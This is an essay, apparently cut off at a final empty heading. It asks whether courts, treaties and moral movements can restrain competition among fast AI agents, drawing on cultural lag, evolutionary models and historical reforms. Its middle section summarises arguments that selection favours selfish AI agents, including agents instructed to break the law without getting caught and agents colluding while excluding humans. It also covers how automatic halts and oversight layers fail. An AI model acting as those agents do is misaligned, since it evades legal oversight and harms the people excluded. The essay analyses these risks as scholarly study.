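# Machine-Speed Competition and Slow Human Institutions

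## The argument from speed

The argument from speed is that people's past success in restraining competition gives little assurance about competition among AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Courts, treaties, customs and reform campaigns have kept much of the competition between merchants, firms and states within bounds. According to the argument, those restraints took decades or centuries to develop, and AI agents compete much faster than people do.

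Two companies that take a dispute over a supply contract to court may wait years for a judgment. Suppose each company has handed its buying and selling to an AI agent, and the two agents exchange one offer a second. During a two-year lawsuit they would make about 63 million offers, and the judge would be ruling on conduct that the agents had since repeated or changed many times. The rate of one a second is only an illustration, but at any similar rate nobody could read each offer before the next one arrived.

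Each of those offers is a strategic interaction, meaning that each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The seller's best price, for example, depends on what the buyer will pay and what rival sellers ask.

### What restrains competition

Competition rewards whoever gains more than the rest, however they do it. A baker can win customers with better bread or with cheaper bread made from adulterated flour. Much of what people call fair competition consists of rules that allow the first method and ban the second.

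Some of those rules are norms, shared expectations about conduct that people, or agents, enforce on one another. Merchants maintain a norm when they expect each other to honour spoken promises and stop dealing with anyone who breaks one. An institution is a lasting set of rules with some means of applying them, such as a court, a regulator, a treaty body or a settled custom. A court helps strangers rely on each other's promises, because whoever breaks one has to pay damages even if the two never meet again. A treaty helps when several states may each be willing to build fewer warships if the others do the same, because it gives each state some reason to expect that the others will.

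A moral movement is an organised effort to change what a society regards as permissible. The campaign against the slave trade is the standard example. While the trade was lawful, even a court that worked well could not punish people for it, so somebody had to change the law.

AI agents are now entering this world of rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the textbook definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who describe an agent as a program that acts on its own, perceives its surroundings, persists over a long period, adapts to change, and forms and pursues goals. Kolt's example is a start-up whose founder uses agents instead of staff. One researches the market, another builds a prototype and a third prepares the pitch to investors, all without human oversight. The research agent could sign a contract to buy non-public data, and the prototype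 agent could negotiate a licence with a patent's owners. If the data seller or the patent owner also uses an agent, software acts for both sides of the deal.

### Commerce and morals

According to an old, optimistic view, competition needs little outside restraint because trade improves the people who take part in it. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, calls this the *doux commerce* thesis, after the French for "gentle commerce". Montesquieu stated it most famously in *The Spirit of the Laws*: "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle". By the mid-eighteenth century this had become conventional wisdom, and Montesquieu and the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart expected trade to tame rulers as well as citizens.

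Hirschman found that writers of the time said surprisingly little about how trade was supposed to do this, perhaps because they thought the answer obvious. The fullest account he could find comes from a handbook of commerce by Samuel Ricard, which first appeared in 1704 and went through new editions for eighty years. Ricard wrote that trade ties people together because they are useful to one another, and that it replaces passion with interest. A merchant needs a good name to borrow and sell, so he avoids vice, or at least the appearance of it, for fear of what present and future acquaintances will think. Hirschman remarks that this involved a little hypocrisy. David Hume and Adam Smith later credited commerce with spreading industriousness, frugality, punctuality and honesty, and on this view the market produces the honesty it needs to run.

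The historian Thomas Haskell gave the idea a narrower and more testable form in a two-part 1985 essay, "Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility". He wanted to explain why a movement against slavery arose. He was arguing against David Brion Davis, who, according to Sinha (2019) in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, had contended that antislavery ideology indirectly legitimised wage work and early capitalism. Haskell replied that class interest could not explain abolitionism or its success. According to the Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, he held that market relations had given people new tools, and a new imagination, for responding to the suffering of slaves. *Bleeding Humanity and Gendered Embodiments*, an article on the abolitionists' sugar boycotts, identifies contract and individual responsibility as the features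 of capitalism that mattered to him. They fostered the sense that a person's actions could affect people far away. Davis and the historian John Ashworth responded in 1987, and Haskell wrote a long rejoinder.

The main objection is that the slave trade was itself commerce on a vast scale. European expansion into the New World, Sinha writes, "rested squarely on the African slave trade". A slave trader could be punctual, sober and careful of his credit. Ricard's mechanism would even have encouraged these habits, since it protects the people whose good opinion a merchant needs, and he did not need the good opinion of the people he bought and sold. Some contemporaries felt the contradiction. *Commerce and Its Discontents* introduces French economic thought of the period with an ode in which a poet named Douin promised that commerce would make France flourish, but also called the trade in human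 beings a "commerce odieux".

Haskell and his critics could both be right. Commerce may have built the plantations and later helped form the conscience that led people to condemn them. If so, the harm came first, and that order matters a great deal. According to Sinha, Davis showed that European thinkers generally did not question slavery until the eighteenth century.

Hirschman also describes a gloomier tradition, which he calls the self-destruction thesis. The economist Fred Hirsch gave it a modern form in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch argued that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint, which they inherited from older societies and largely from religion. He thought the habit of seeking individual advantage wears these virtues away. If Hirsch is right, something other than the market has to renew them.

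### The premises

The argument from speed takes no side on whether trade is good for the character. It runs as follows.

1. Human competition turned out tolerably in part because institutions restrained it.
2. Those institutions adapted over decades or centuries.
3. Competition among AI agents runs far faster than competition among people.
4. Where competition changes faster than its restraints, harm builds up, and some of it lasts.
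5. Neither norms among agents nor faster human institutions will close the gap.

Therefore the human record gives little assurance that competition among AI agents will turn out tolerably.

The argument concludes only that "we have coped with competition before" is a weak reason for expecting competition among AI agents to end well. Someone can accept this without believing that it will end badly. The words "in part" also make the opening premise compatible with the views of Montesquieu and Haskell. Commerce may have softened manners, as long as courts, laws and movements achieved things that commerce alone would not have. A reader who thinks that markets civilise people unaided will reject the opening premise, and may even expect faster markets to civilise people faster.

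The fourth premise has a long history in sociology, where it is known as cultural lag. The argument depends heavily on the premise's last clause, because if people could undo all the harm once the rules caught up, slow institutions would cause only temporary harm. The fifth premise is needed because a difference in speed might not matter. Agents might develop good norms at machine speed, or governments might use software to monitor and judge software, and either could restrain the competition even if parliaments and appeal courts stayed slow.

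### Selection among AI agents

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, made much of this argument early on in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on living things, and that the systems that spread will tend to be selfish. Selection here means that some agents or strategies spread more than others because they gain more resources, users or copies.

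Hendrycks takes his test for when selection occurs from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who named three conditions. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three. He expects developers to build many agents for many purposes and to base new ones on old ones, and he expects customers to copy or buy more of those that work best. The conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the web browser as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft now builds Internet Explorer's replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

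Behind the conditions stands the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where z is the amount of the trait that an agent has (say, its readiness to break a rule), w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. It is zero if all agents have the same amount of the trait, or if all spread equally well. The last term measures how far successors differ from their originals, and if they differ enough it can cancel whatever selection has gained.

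The equation measures change per generation, so shorter generations mean faster change in calendar time. If one strategy leaves 1% more copies than its rival in every generation, its numbers relative to the rival double in about 70 generations. That takes about 1,750 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as in humans, and 70 minutes if it lasts one minute. Hendrycks expects that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. In an illustrative story about the risk, which he calls speculative and far from certain, agents rewrite their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. That rate is a guess about how fast designs might change, which is separate from how often agents with a fixed design bargain with one another. The third premise can be true of either rate.

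Hendrycks argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whatever they intend, as a cuckoo does. He imagines some companies that instruct their agents never to break the law, and less scrupulous ones that instruct theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has every option the first has and more, so it does better on average, and competitors copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument briefly and gives a less obvious example: an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems has behaved selfishly in this sense, because people end up with less control over the internal workings of those systems.

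Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, but Hendrycks argues that this should not reassure anyone. Animals and people help their relatives, those who can return the favour, and those who can affect their reputation. He thinks it reasonable to expect favours and reputation to encourage cooperation among AI agents too. But people would have little to offer agents far more capable than themselves, and they are not kin. The agents could therefore cooperate with one another and exclude humans, much as slave traders dealt honestly with one another but not with the people they shipped.

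Hendrycks does not go as far as the fifth premise. He proposes better training incentives, something like an artificial conscience inside the system, and institutions that encourage cooperation. He says each has flaws, but several together would work better than any one alone. He also allows that unprecedented worldwide coordination could stop the competition that drives selection.

### The slowness of law

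Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, approach the subject from the side of institutions. They say that the technology moves fast and the law "very slowly", and that some governments are reluctant to regulate at all. They cite a 2024 study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. American platforms took down deepfakes that users reported as copyright infringements but left up those reported as privacy violations, because a specific law covered the copyright complaints but not the privacy ones. In their view, an institution that fails to adapt has still chosen a future, the one that the old rules produce by default. Their main worry, though, is that countries will diverge as their institutions respond differently, which is quite different from the argument from speed.

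Kolt comes closer, arguing that AI agents could do damage even while obeying existing law, which was written for people and human organisations. There may be billions of agents making rapid, small decisions that are each harmless but destructive together. Kolt is also wary of letting AI systems write new rules at their own speed. People might be unable to know what the law was at a given moment, and rules that changed in real time would lack the generality and publicity that make them law. Law and agents would also shape each other, since agents that help to draft or enforce the rules can bend them in their own favour.

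Kolt counters that law has for centuries dealt with corporations and governments, whose powers exceed those of any individual, using concepts first developed for individual people, such as the guilty mind and the reasonable person. Kolt calls the results "mixed".

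## What a mismatch of speed is and when it causes harm

A slow institution can restrain fast conduct through standing rules, which lawmakers make in advance and which apply to new acts without revision. If a program sells a million fake concert tickets in one afternoon, the ordinary law against fraud already covers every sale, and a single prosecution can deal with all of them. The same would be true if the program ran a thousand times faster.

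A large gap in speed between agents and courts therefore does no harm by itself. Whether it does harm depends largely on which speeds differ, and discussions often treat four different speeds as one.

### Four speeds

The speed of acting is how often agents take a step such as making an offer or changing a price. Agents work at machine speed when people can no longer review each action before the next one follows. In most kinds of business, a thousand actions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, is fast enough to count.

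Enforcement time is how long courts and regulators take to apply an existing rule to a breach, including finding the breach, gathering evidence and collecting any money owed. Adaptation time is how long they take to make a new rule or change an old one. Moral beliefs change at their own pace, and sometimes, as with the slave trade, they have to change before lawmakers will act.

Correction time is the time from the start of a harmful practice to its effective restraint. For the ticket fraud, it consists of enforcement time alone. Suppose instead that agents start booking every free appointment at public clinics and reselling them, in a country where no rule forbids it. Officials notice after a month, take two years to pass a ban and need another six months to enforce it effectively, so correction time is 31 months. The institutional lag is the first 25 months, when patients suffer because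 the rule does not yet exist. Hiring more judges would shorten only the last six months.

### Cultural lag and later theories

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the gap between fast and slow parts of society its best-known name, cultural lag. Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag* traces his first systematic account of it to 1922. Ogburn separated material culture, such as machines, houses and raw materials, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and beliefs by which people adjust to material conditions. Lag is the period when those conditions have changed and the adaptive culture has not.

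One of his examples was the American forest. Early settlers had more trees than they could use, so clearing land quickly made sense. People kept felling trees in the same way as the population grew and railways and factories spread. Ogburn thought a large conservation movement should have begun around the 1870s, but by his account it did not begin before 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. He admitted that both dates were hard to fix. He also accepted that beliefs sometimes change before material things do, though he thought that in modern times material things usually changed first.

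*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) defines the "pacing problem", a narrower idea, as the notion that laws and regulations are less and less able to keep up with technological innovation. The article links it to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British writer David Collingridge. The dilemma is that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but they know least about its effects then, and by the time they know more, it is hard to change.

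*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy, where regulators write rules for information technology as it exists at the time, and the technology soon changes in ways the rules don't cover. Askland also worries about whether judges understand the facts, since a judge who misreads them cannot apply even a sound principle well. In the foreword, Peter French goes much further and predicts, without offering measurements, that an increasing lag would grow exponentially until law and ethics became irrelevant.

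In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman starts from the division of powers, in which legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge past acts, and the executive deals with the present. He worries that when the economy speeds up, legislatures struggle to keep up and power shifts to executives, who can issue orders quickly. He also doubts that businesses will press for better law. Merchants once needed predictable courts partly because goods and payments took months to arrive, but firms that trade across the world in seconds may prefer flexible deals and private arbitration.

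In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, Hartmut Rosa describes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, each of which speeds up the others. He calls the effect on politics desynchronisation. Democratic debate cannot speed up much, because people need time to hear one another out, and it may even slow down as citizens share fewer assumptions.

These accounts differ about what falls behind what, and therefore about the remedy. Ogburn compared customs with material conditions of all kinds. Writers on the pacing problem compare regulation with particular technologies, so they look for quicker or more flexible regulation. In Scheuerman's and Rosa's view, quicker regulation could make matters worse if ministers achieved it by going around parliament. The argument from speed draws on all of these accounts, but the fast party in it is a population of agents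 that respond to rules and, unlike a forest, can look for loopholes in them.

### How often law really falls behind

In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses complains that people who say the law cannot keep up rarely explain what keeping up would mean. All conduct is already subject to law, so most inventions require little legal change. Murder is illegal whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device, and drivers of the latest cars must follow the existing rules of the road.

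Courts can also adapt old rules without waiting for parliament, since a judge cannot refuse to decide a case merely because the law is unclear. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract took effect if one side accepted it by telex, a machine that sent typed messages by wire. Acceptance by telephone counted at the time and place where the other side received it, while acceptance by post followed a different rule. Telex was written like a letter but instantaneous like the telephone, and the court applied the telephone rule. As early as 1815 another judge declined to apply the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air above his land up to the heavens, which would have let every farmer sue a balloonist who floated over his field.

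Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argues that talk of law lagging behind technology obscures four distinct problems. A technology may call for a special law, such as a ban or subsidy. It may make existing law uncertain, as when Tennessee courts had to decide whether a divorcing couple's frozen embryos were children or property. The state's supreme court eventually treated them as neither. Existing rules may also cover too much or too little. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park would exclude a silent car that bounced harmlessly off people, but might allow a noisy hovering machine. Finally, a rule may become obsolete because the reason for it no longer exists.

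Speed makes some of these problems worse than others. Even great speed need not make legal uncertainty much worse, because one test case may settle the status of a million identical acts. Speed is a bigger problem when a rule covers too little. If agents search for profitable conduct just outside the rule's wording, they may find it, copy it and move on before anyone redrafts the rule. A rule may also become obsolete all at once. For example, a duty to print a warning in large type stops protecting people once software reads the offers for them.

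Bennett Moses also objects to the picture of law always losing a race with technology, because it assumes that the progress of both can be measured on one scale. But she grants that many legal problems arise when technology makes new kinds of conduct possible. She suggests looking at the whole legal system, including agencies, courts and law reform bodies, because no one can draft a statute that fits every future technology.

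*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a harder line, arguing that the general tools of the common law, which judges build up case by case, are already the best available. It describes a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and soon breaks down. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a new statute for each invention, but it helps less where harm is irreversible, because a common-law court usually waits for an injured person to bring a case.

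Sociologists have also objected that cultural lag is too vague to test. Brinkman and Brinkman, who defend the concept as a way to explain and anticipate social problems, quote a critic who thought a theory with lags could fit almost any set of facts. C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that the concept presented value judgements as statements about a sequence in time. Osborne argues in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* that the hypothesis assumes that the parts of a culture belong together and that change is progress, and that it relies on a biased selection of cases. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* suggests that the idea lasted because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

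The forest example partly supports the critics. The year conservation began is more or less on record, but the year it should have begun is a matter of judgement, and a timber company would have chosen a later one. Anyone who claims a lag therefore has to name the harm, the rule that would have prevented it and the date from which the rule was worth having.

### A lawsuit and a five-second halt

If two agents interact 1,000 times an hour, day and night, the number of interactions during any response is 1,000 multiplied by the number of hours the response takes.

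| Response | Time | Interactions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| Order from an official on duty | 8 hours | 8,000 |
| Public consultation | 30 days | 720,000 |
| Lawsuit | 3 years | 26.3 million |
| Campaign for a new law | 25 years | 219 million |

The table assumes a constant rate and agents that never stop. Its count of interactions is also a poor measure of harm, because most of the 26.3 million may be honest trades, or a court may be able to undo the dishonest ones.

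Money shows where the count begins to matter. Suppose one agent cheats the other of a cent in every interaction, which comes to about $263,000 over three years. Its owner has an even chance of losing in court and would then have to pay $1 million. The expected cost is $500,000, so the cheating does not pay, and a sensible owner would never start. Here the standing rule works long before the judgment. But if the owner has only $400,000 to lose, the expected cost is at most $200,000 and cheating pays. In general the rule deters an owner who cares only about money when

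pF > grT

where p is the chance of losing in court, F the amount the owner would really have to pay, g the gain from each interaction, r the number of interactions an hour and T the enforcement time in hours.

Speed raises the right-hand side. If the court fines the owner for each act, speed also raises the left-hand side, and the two may cancel out. The rule weakens when the fines exceed what the owner can pay, when speed makes cheating harder to detect, or when money cannot repair the harm. A legal duty to keep records strengthens the rule, since an agent that cheats millions of times leaves millions of entries for investigators to find.

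### How quickly a harmful strategy can spread

Enforcement is only part of the problem, because strategies themselves change. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is with an agent that uses some harmful strategy, so that the odds of meeting it are 1 to 9,999. If those odds double at a fixed interval D, the time until half of all encounters are harmful is

t = D × log₂(9,999) ≈ 13.3 D

This takes about 66 years if the odds double every five years, as they might for a business practice that people copy from one another, and about 13 days if they double every day.

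For half of that time the strategy is rare enough to escape notice, since its share stays below 1% for the first 6.7 doublings. A regulator who spots it at 1% has about 33 years to act before it reaches one half in the slow case, and less than a week in the fast case. Suppose the regulator needs three years to change the rules. In the slow case, the new rule arrives when the share is still about 1.5%. In the fast case, the same three-year process produces the rule years after the strategy has become normal.

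The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the strategy's advantage stays constant however common it becomes, that copying is easy, and that nobody on the other side adapts. Fraud often pays less as it spreads, because victims grow wary and there are fewer honest partners left to cheat. If defenders share a countermeasure every hour, a strategy that doubles daily may never spread far. In a small population, a rare strategy can also die out by chance.

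Doubling the odds at each step is also a large advantage. A strategy that leaves only 1% more copies than its rivals in each generation needs about 925 generations to make the same climb. The calculation doesn't depend on how often agents interact, since two agents may trade a thousand times an hour for years without any change of design. Adaptation time therefore depends much more on the interval D than on the number of trades.

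### Models with two clocks

In both calculations the surroundings stand still while the agents act. Biologists and mathematicians have built models in which strategies change their environment and the environment in turn changes which strategies pay. Joshua Weitz and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, used this pair of equations:

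ε dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x, n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[−1 + (1 + θ)x]

Here x is the share of individuals who use a common resource sparingly, and n is the state of the resource, from 0 when it is exhausted to 1 when it is full. The function g is how much more sparing individuals earn than greedy ones, and θ is how strongly sparing individuals restore the resource compared with how strongly greedy ones degrade it. A small ε means strategies change quickly compared with the resource.

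In the central case, greed is more rewarding when the resource is full, and restraint is more rewarding when it is nearly gone. The system can then cycle from plenty to greed, exhaustion, restraint and back to plenty. The speed ratio ε affects the course of these cycles but does not decide whether the system can settle at a balance between the extremes. That depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether restraint becomes more or less rewarding as more individuals practise it.

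Andrew Tilman, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, studied a wider range of environments, including some that grow back or decay on their own. In their framework relative speed can decide the outcome. A simple system of this type shows how:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(x − ½) − 2(n − ½)]

dn/dt = k(x − n)

Let x be the share of agents that behave honestly and n the laxness of enforcement. Honesty is more advantageous when others are honest (the first term in the square brackets) and less so when enforcement is lax (the second). The regulator adjusts enforcement at speed k, relaxing it as conduct improves and tightening it as conduct worsens.

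The system is in balance at x = n = ½. Small disturbances near this point die away if k is greater than ¼ and grow if k is smaller. A quick regulator catches each rise in cheating early, and the market settles down. A slow one is still relaxing enforcement when cheating rises and still cracking down after it has faded, so honest and dishonest periods alternate endlessly. The payoffs are the same in both cases. If everything in the system ran ten times faster, including k, the same events would take a tenth of the time.

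These models assume that strategies spread smoothly according to their success, that nobody plans ahead, and that every loss is reversible, so they cannot show a harm that outlasts its cause. Together they support the limited claim that relative speed can make a stable arrangement unstable under some payoffs but not under others.

Real rules and the competitors they restrain also change in response to each other, a process called co-evolution. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) offers a framework for this process based on the Price equation. It separates selection between groups, such as firms, from selection inside them, and separates the people in each group from the AI agents, with further terms for their effects on one another. In this framework, institutional rules act by changing the payoffs. Keeping the terms separate is useful here because the changes they describe can happen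 at different speeds. A firm could replace its agents many times before it replaced its staff, and its staff several times before a regulator changed a rule.

### Time compression

*There is plenty of time at the bottom*, by the researcher Anders Sandberg (2018), is the most direct study of speed itself. Sandberg argues that trouble comes from unequal speeds, since "if everything speeded up equally, there would be no change". He distinguishes two gaps. A cybernetic gap opens when a process runs faster than whatever controls it, and an ethical gap opens when it runs faster than people can decide what it should do. In a heating system, a thermostat could close the cybernetic gap, but a person would still have to choose the temperature.

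Control can fail quite suddenly. A helmsman who reacts too slowly oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side, much as the market does under the slow regulator. The boat steadies once he reacts quickly enough, but he can lose control again if conditions speed up. Empires had the same difficulty, because an emperor could not hold a province that could arm itself before troops arrived from the capital. One way around this was to give local governors the power to act at once.

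Sandberg observes that many human systems stack fast layers on top of slow ones. Constitutions change slowly and support laws, which support policies, with social norms and fashions above them. The arrangement works as long as each layer can observe and correct the one above it. He suggests that a failure of this oversight may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial instruments or what they implied. On this account, a parliament does not need to match the speed of software as long as a layer between them can.

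An automatic halt, such as the ones stock exchanges use, is one candidate for that middle layer. Sandberg points out that how well it works depends on its trigger. A halt stops the system needlessly if the signal can appear when nothing is wrong, and it misses any trouble that comes without the signal, which may leave people feeling safer than they are. So the five-second halt in the table, with its 1.4 interactions, counts as a success only if somebody knew in advance what to look for. Discovering a new kind of harm still takes as long as gathering the evidence, and faster computers shorten that only where computing was the bottleneck.

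Fast systems may also deal mainly with one another and keep human contact to a minimum, because the slowest participant in any exchange sets the pace. Institutions can also be harmed by changing too quickly. Sandberg thinks that people and organisations have something like a "change budget", an amount of change they can absorb without losing what made them worth keeping. A court that rewrote its principles every week might keep up with the agents but lose much of what makes it a court.

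But speed does not always favour the agents, because faster computing also strengthens the state. A government can now search for a person in real time, which once took a long bureaucratic process. Sandberg adds that oversight of this surveillance has hardly kept pace, so a government that catches up with the agents may outpace its own overseers. He also notes that moving faster can reduce some dangers by shortening the time the world spends in a risky period.

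In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025 had arrived within a decade. If events had also moved ten times faster, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis about 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Presidents and parliaments would still have needed their usual time to think and argue, and a three-year lawsuit would have spanned thirty years' worth of change.

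A ratio of ten may matter more than the millions of interactions in the earlier example because it applies to the arrival of new situations. New situations force institutions to change their rules, whereas millions of trades may all raise the same old question. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a decade in which new situations arrive ten times as fast. They expect advanced AI to help with many of the resulting problems, but they warn that some decisions would come before that help. A few of those decisions could produce lock-in, where rules or values become so firmly fixed that they are very hard to correct later.

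The thought experiment illustrates a tenfold mismatch but is not evidence that one will happen. The size of the mismatch also depends on how much of society stays slow. Many inventions of the past century needed factories, trained workers and long trials, and a world that could speed up all of these might have sped up some of its institutions too. The ratio of the two speeds would then be less than ten, though it could still be well above one.

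### When to blame lag

A long delay between a harm and its remedy does not prove that slow institutions were at fault. Four questions help to decide.

1. Was the change fast, compared with the time the institution normally needs to respond?
2. Did people know about the harm, or could they have found out?
3. Was a workable remedy available?
4. Did slow procedure delay the remedy, or did people who gained from the harm block it?

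Lag is mostly to blame when the change was fast, people knew of the harm, a remedy was available and procedure delayed it. If nobody knew of the harm, better monitoring would have helped more than a faster parliament. If no remedy existed, people first had to invent one. If those who profited were strong enough to block a remedy, a faster legislature might only have rejected it sooner.

Procedure and self-interest are hard to separate in practice, and Ogburn's explanation of lag includes both. He noted that most American state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions, which delays any reform. He also observed that the people who need a change are often not the ones who would have to pay for it, as in the case of compensation for workplace accidents. Slow procedure helps those who would pay, since every additional stage is another chance to stop the bill. Fast profits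 also help them, because a practice that enriches its owners within weeks gives them money to defend it before the first hearing.

One way to tell the two apart is to look at how quickly the same institution acts when powerful people want it to. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their trades, began smashing machines in November 1811 and destroyed 1,100 of them in about three months, according to French's foreword to the volume edited by Marchant and colleagues. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence in 1812. If a legislature that can adapt within months when it chooses takes decades to address some other harm, slow procedure can explain only part of the delay.

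The evidence from the American forests is mixed. Railways and settlement spread over decades, so Congress had many sessions in which to act. Some observers foresaw the growth of population and industry, but by Ogburn's account they did not grasp what it would mean for the forests. A remedy existed, because foresters in western Europe already knew how to cut timber without using up the forest. Many private owners were still felling in the old way when Ogburn wrote in 1922, long after the case for conservation had become familiar. Ignorance and profit probably explain more of Ogburn's quarter-century lag than the pace of legislation does.

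## How quickly human norms, courts and treaties have changed

The second premise of the argument from speed is that human institutions adapted over decades or centuries. To check this in a given case, it helps to know when people first organised to change a rule, when the rule formally changed, and when most of the people it applied to complied. The last date is the hardest to establish, and it often falls years after the formal change.

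### Slavery and footbinding

Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in May 1787. One of them, Thomas Clarkson, toured the slaving ports to collect testimony from sailors, along with shackles and thumbscrews to show the public. A parliamentary committee heard witnesses in 1790 and 1791, and the Commons then rejected William Wilberforce's bill by 163 votes to 88. In 1792, 519 petitions reached Parliament, and the Commons voted to end the trade by 1796. The Lords insisted on hearing the evidence themselves and did not pass the measure.

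War with France and a slave uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue then made reform look dangerous, and Parliament did not ban the slave trade until March 1807. Some British merchants carried on because they risked only fines and the loss of a ship. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading a crime punishable by transportation to a penal colony, which stopped most of the remaining direct British trade.

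The founders of the 1787 abolition campaign had left slavery itself alone because they thought the slave trade was an easier target. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and granted the owners £20 million in compensation. It also made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, as "apprentices" until 1838.

Footbinding in China was about a thousand years old when the campaign against it began. Families bound young girls' feet so tightly that the bones broke and the feet stayed small. Manchu emperors had tried to ban it in the seventeenth century and given up. The missionary John MacGowan founded the first anti-footbinding society in Xiamen in 1874, and Chinese reformers and foreign residents organised much larger ones in the 1890s. The imperial court issued an edict against footbinding in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912.

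Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) cites figures from Dingxian, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie uses the marriage market to explain both why the custom lasted so long and why it ended so suddenly. Parents bound a daughter's feet because they believed that no respectable family would otherwise take her as a bride. No family could stop alone without harming its daughter's prospects, even if every family would have preferred to stop together. Members of the new anti-footbinding societies therefore promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families in a district had joined, a girl with natural feet could find a husband, so parents no longer had a reason to bind their daughters' feet.

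Kwame Anthony Appiah explains the end of footbinding differently in *The Honor Code* (2010). Chinese critics had made the case against the practice long before, so new arguments cannot explain the timing. He thinks educated men began to see footbinding as foreigners saw it and felt it as a national disgrace. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer an economic explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), drawing on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly rural women. They argue that binding kept small girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that families gave it up when factory cloth made that work worthless. All three accounts may be partly true, but they differ on whether reformers with the same pledges could have succeeded fifty years earlier. If Bossen and Gates are right, the reformers probably could not have.

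### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

In 1899, a group of states promised at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders instead of projectiles and let the wind carry it to the French lines. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole by banning the use of poison gas in war however an army delivered it. But states could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states agreed to ban possession and accept inspections. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. Syria, however, went on using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013.

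The ozone treaty was much quicker. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

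Ozone was comparatively easy for several reasons. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell the substitutes. The harm included skin cancer among voters in the countries that had to act first. Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced trade restrictions, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. The negotiators also allowed members to tighten the limits on a listed gas by a two-thirds majority, with the new limits binding everyone without another round of ratification, so the treaty could adapt faster.

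Poison gas was harder to ban than CFCs. A state that gave up its stocks while its enemy kept some could lose a war, and inspectors had to be able to tell a weapons plant from a pesticide factory. Although the Montreal Protocol on CFCs was agreed quickly, the harm has continued because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not recover until around 2066.

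### How long a civil case takes

Courts mostly apply existing rules, so their delays are part of enforcement time. In England and Wales in early 2025, small claims took an average of about 50 weeks to reach trial and larger claims about 75 weeks, according to the Ministry of Justice. In the American federal courts, the median civil case that reaches trial does so nearly three years after filing, according to official statistics. Only about one civil case in a hundred reaches trial, and the median for all civil cases is about a year or less. Cases that are appealed take longer still.

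The trial usually lasts a few days. The parties spend most of the rest of the case exchanging documents and waiting for a judge, which is why automated courts appeal to some reformers. But these figures describe cases under settled law. When the law is unsettled, people outside the case may not know how it applies to them until an appeal court rules.

### Rules for AI so far

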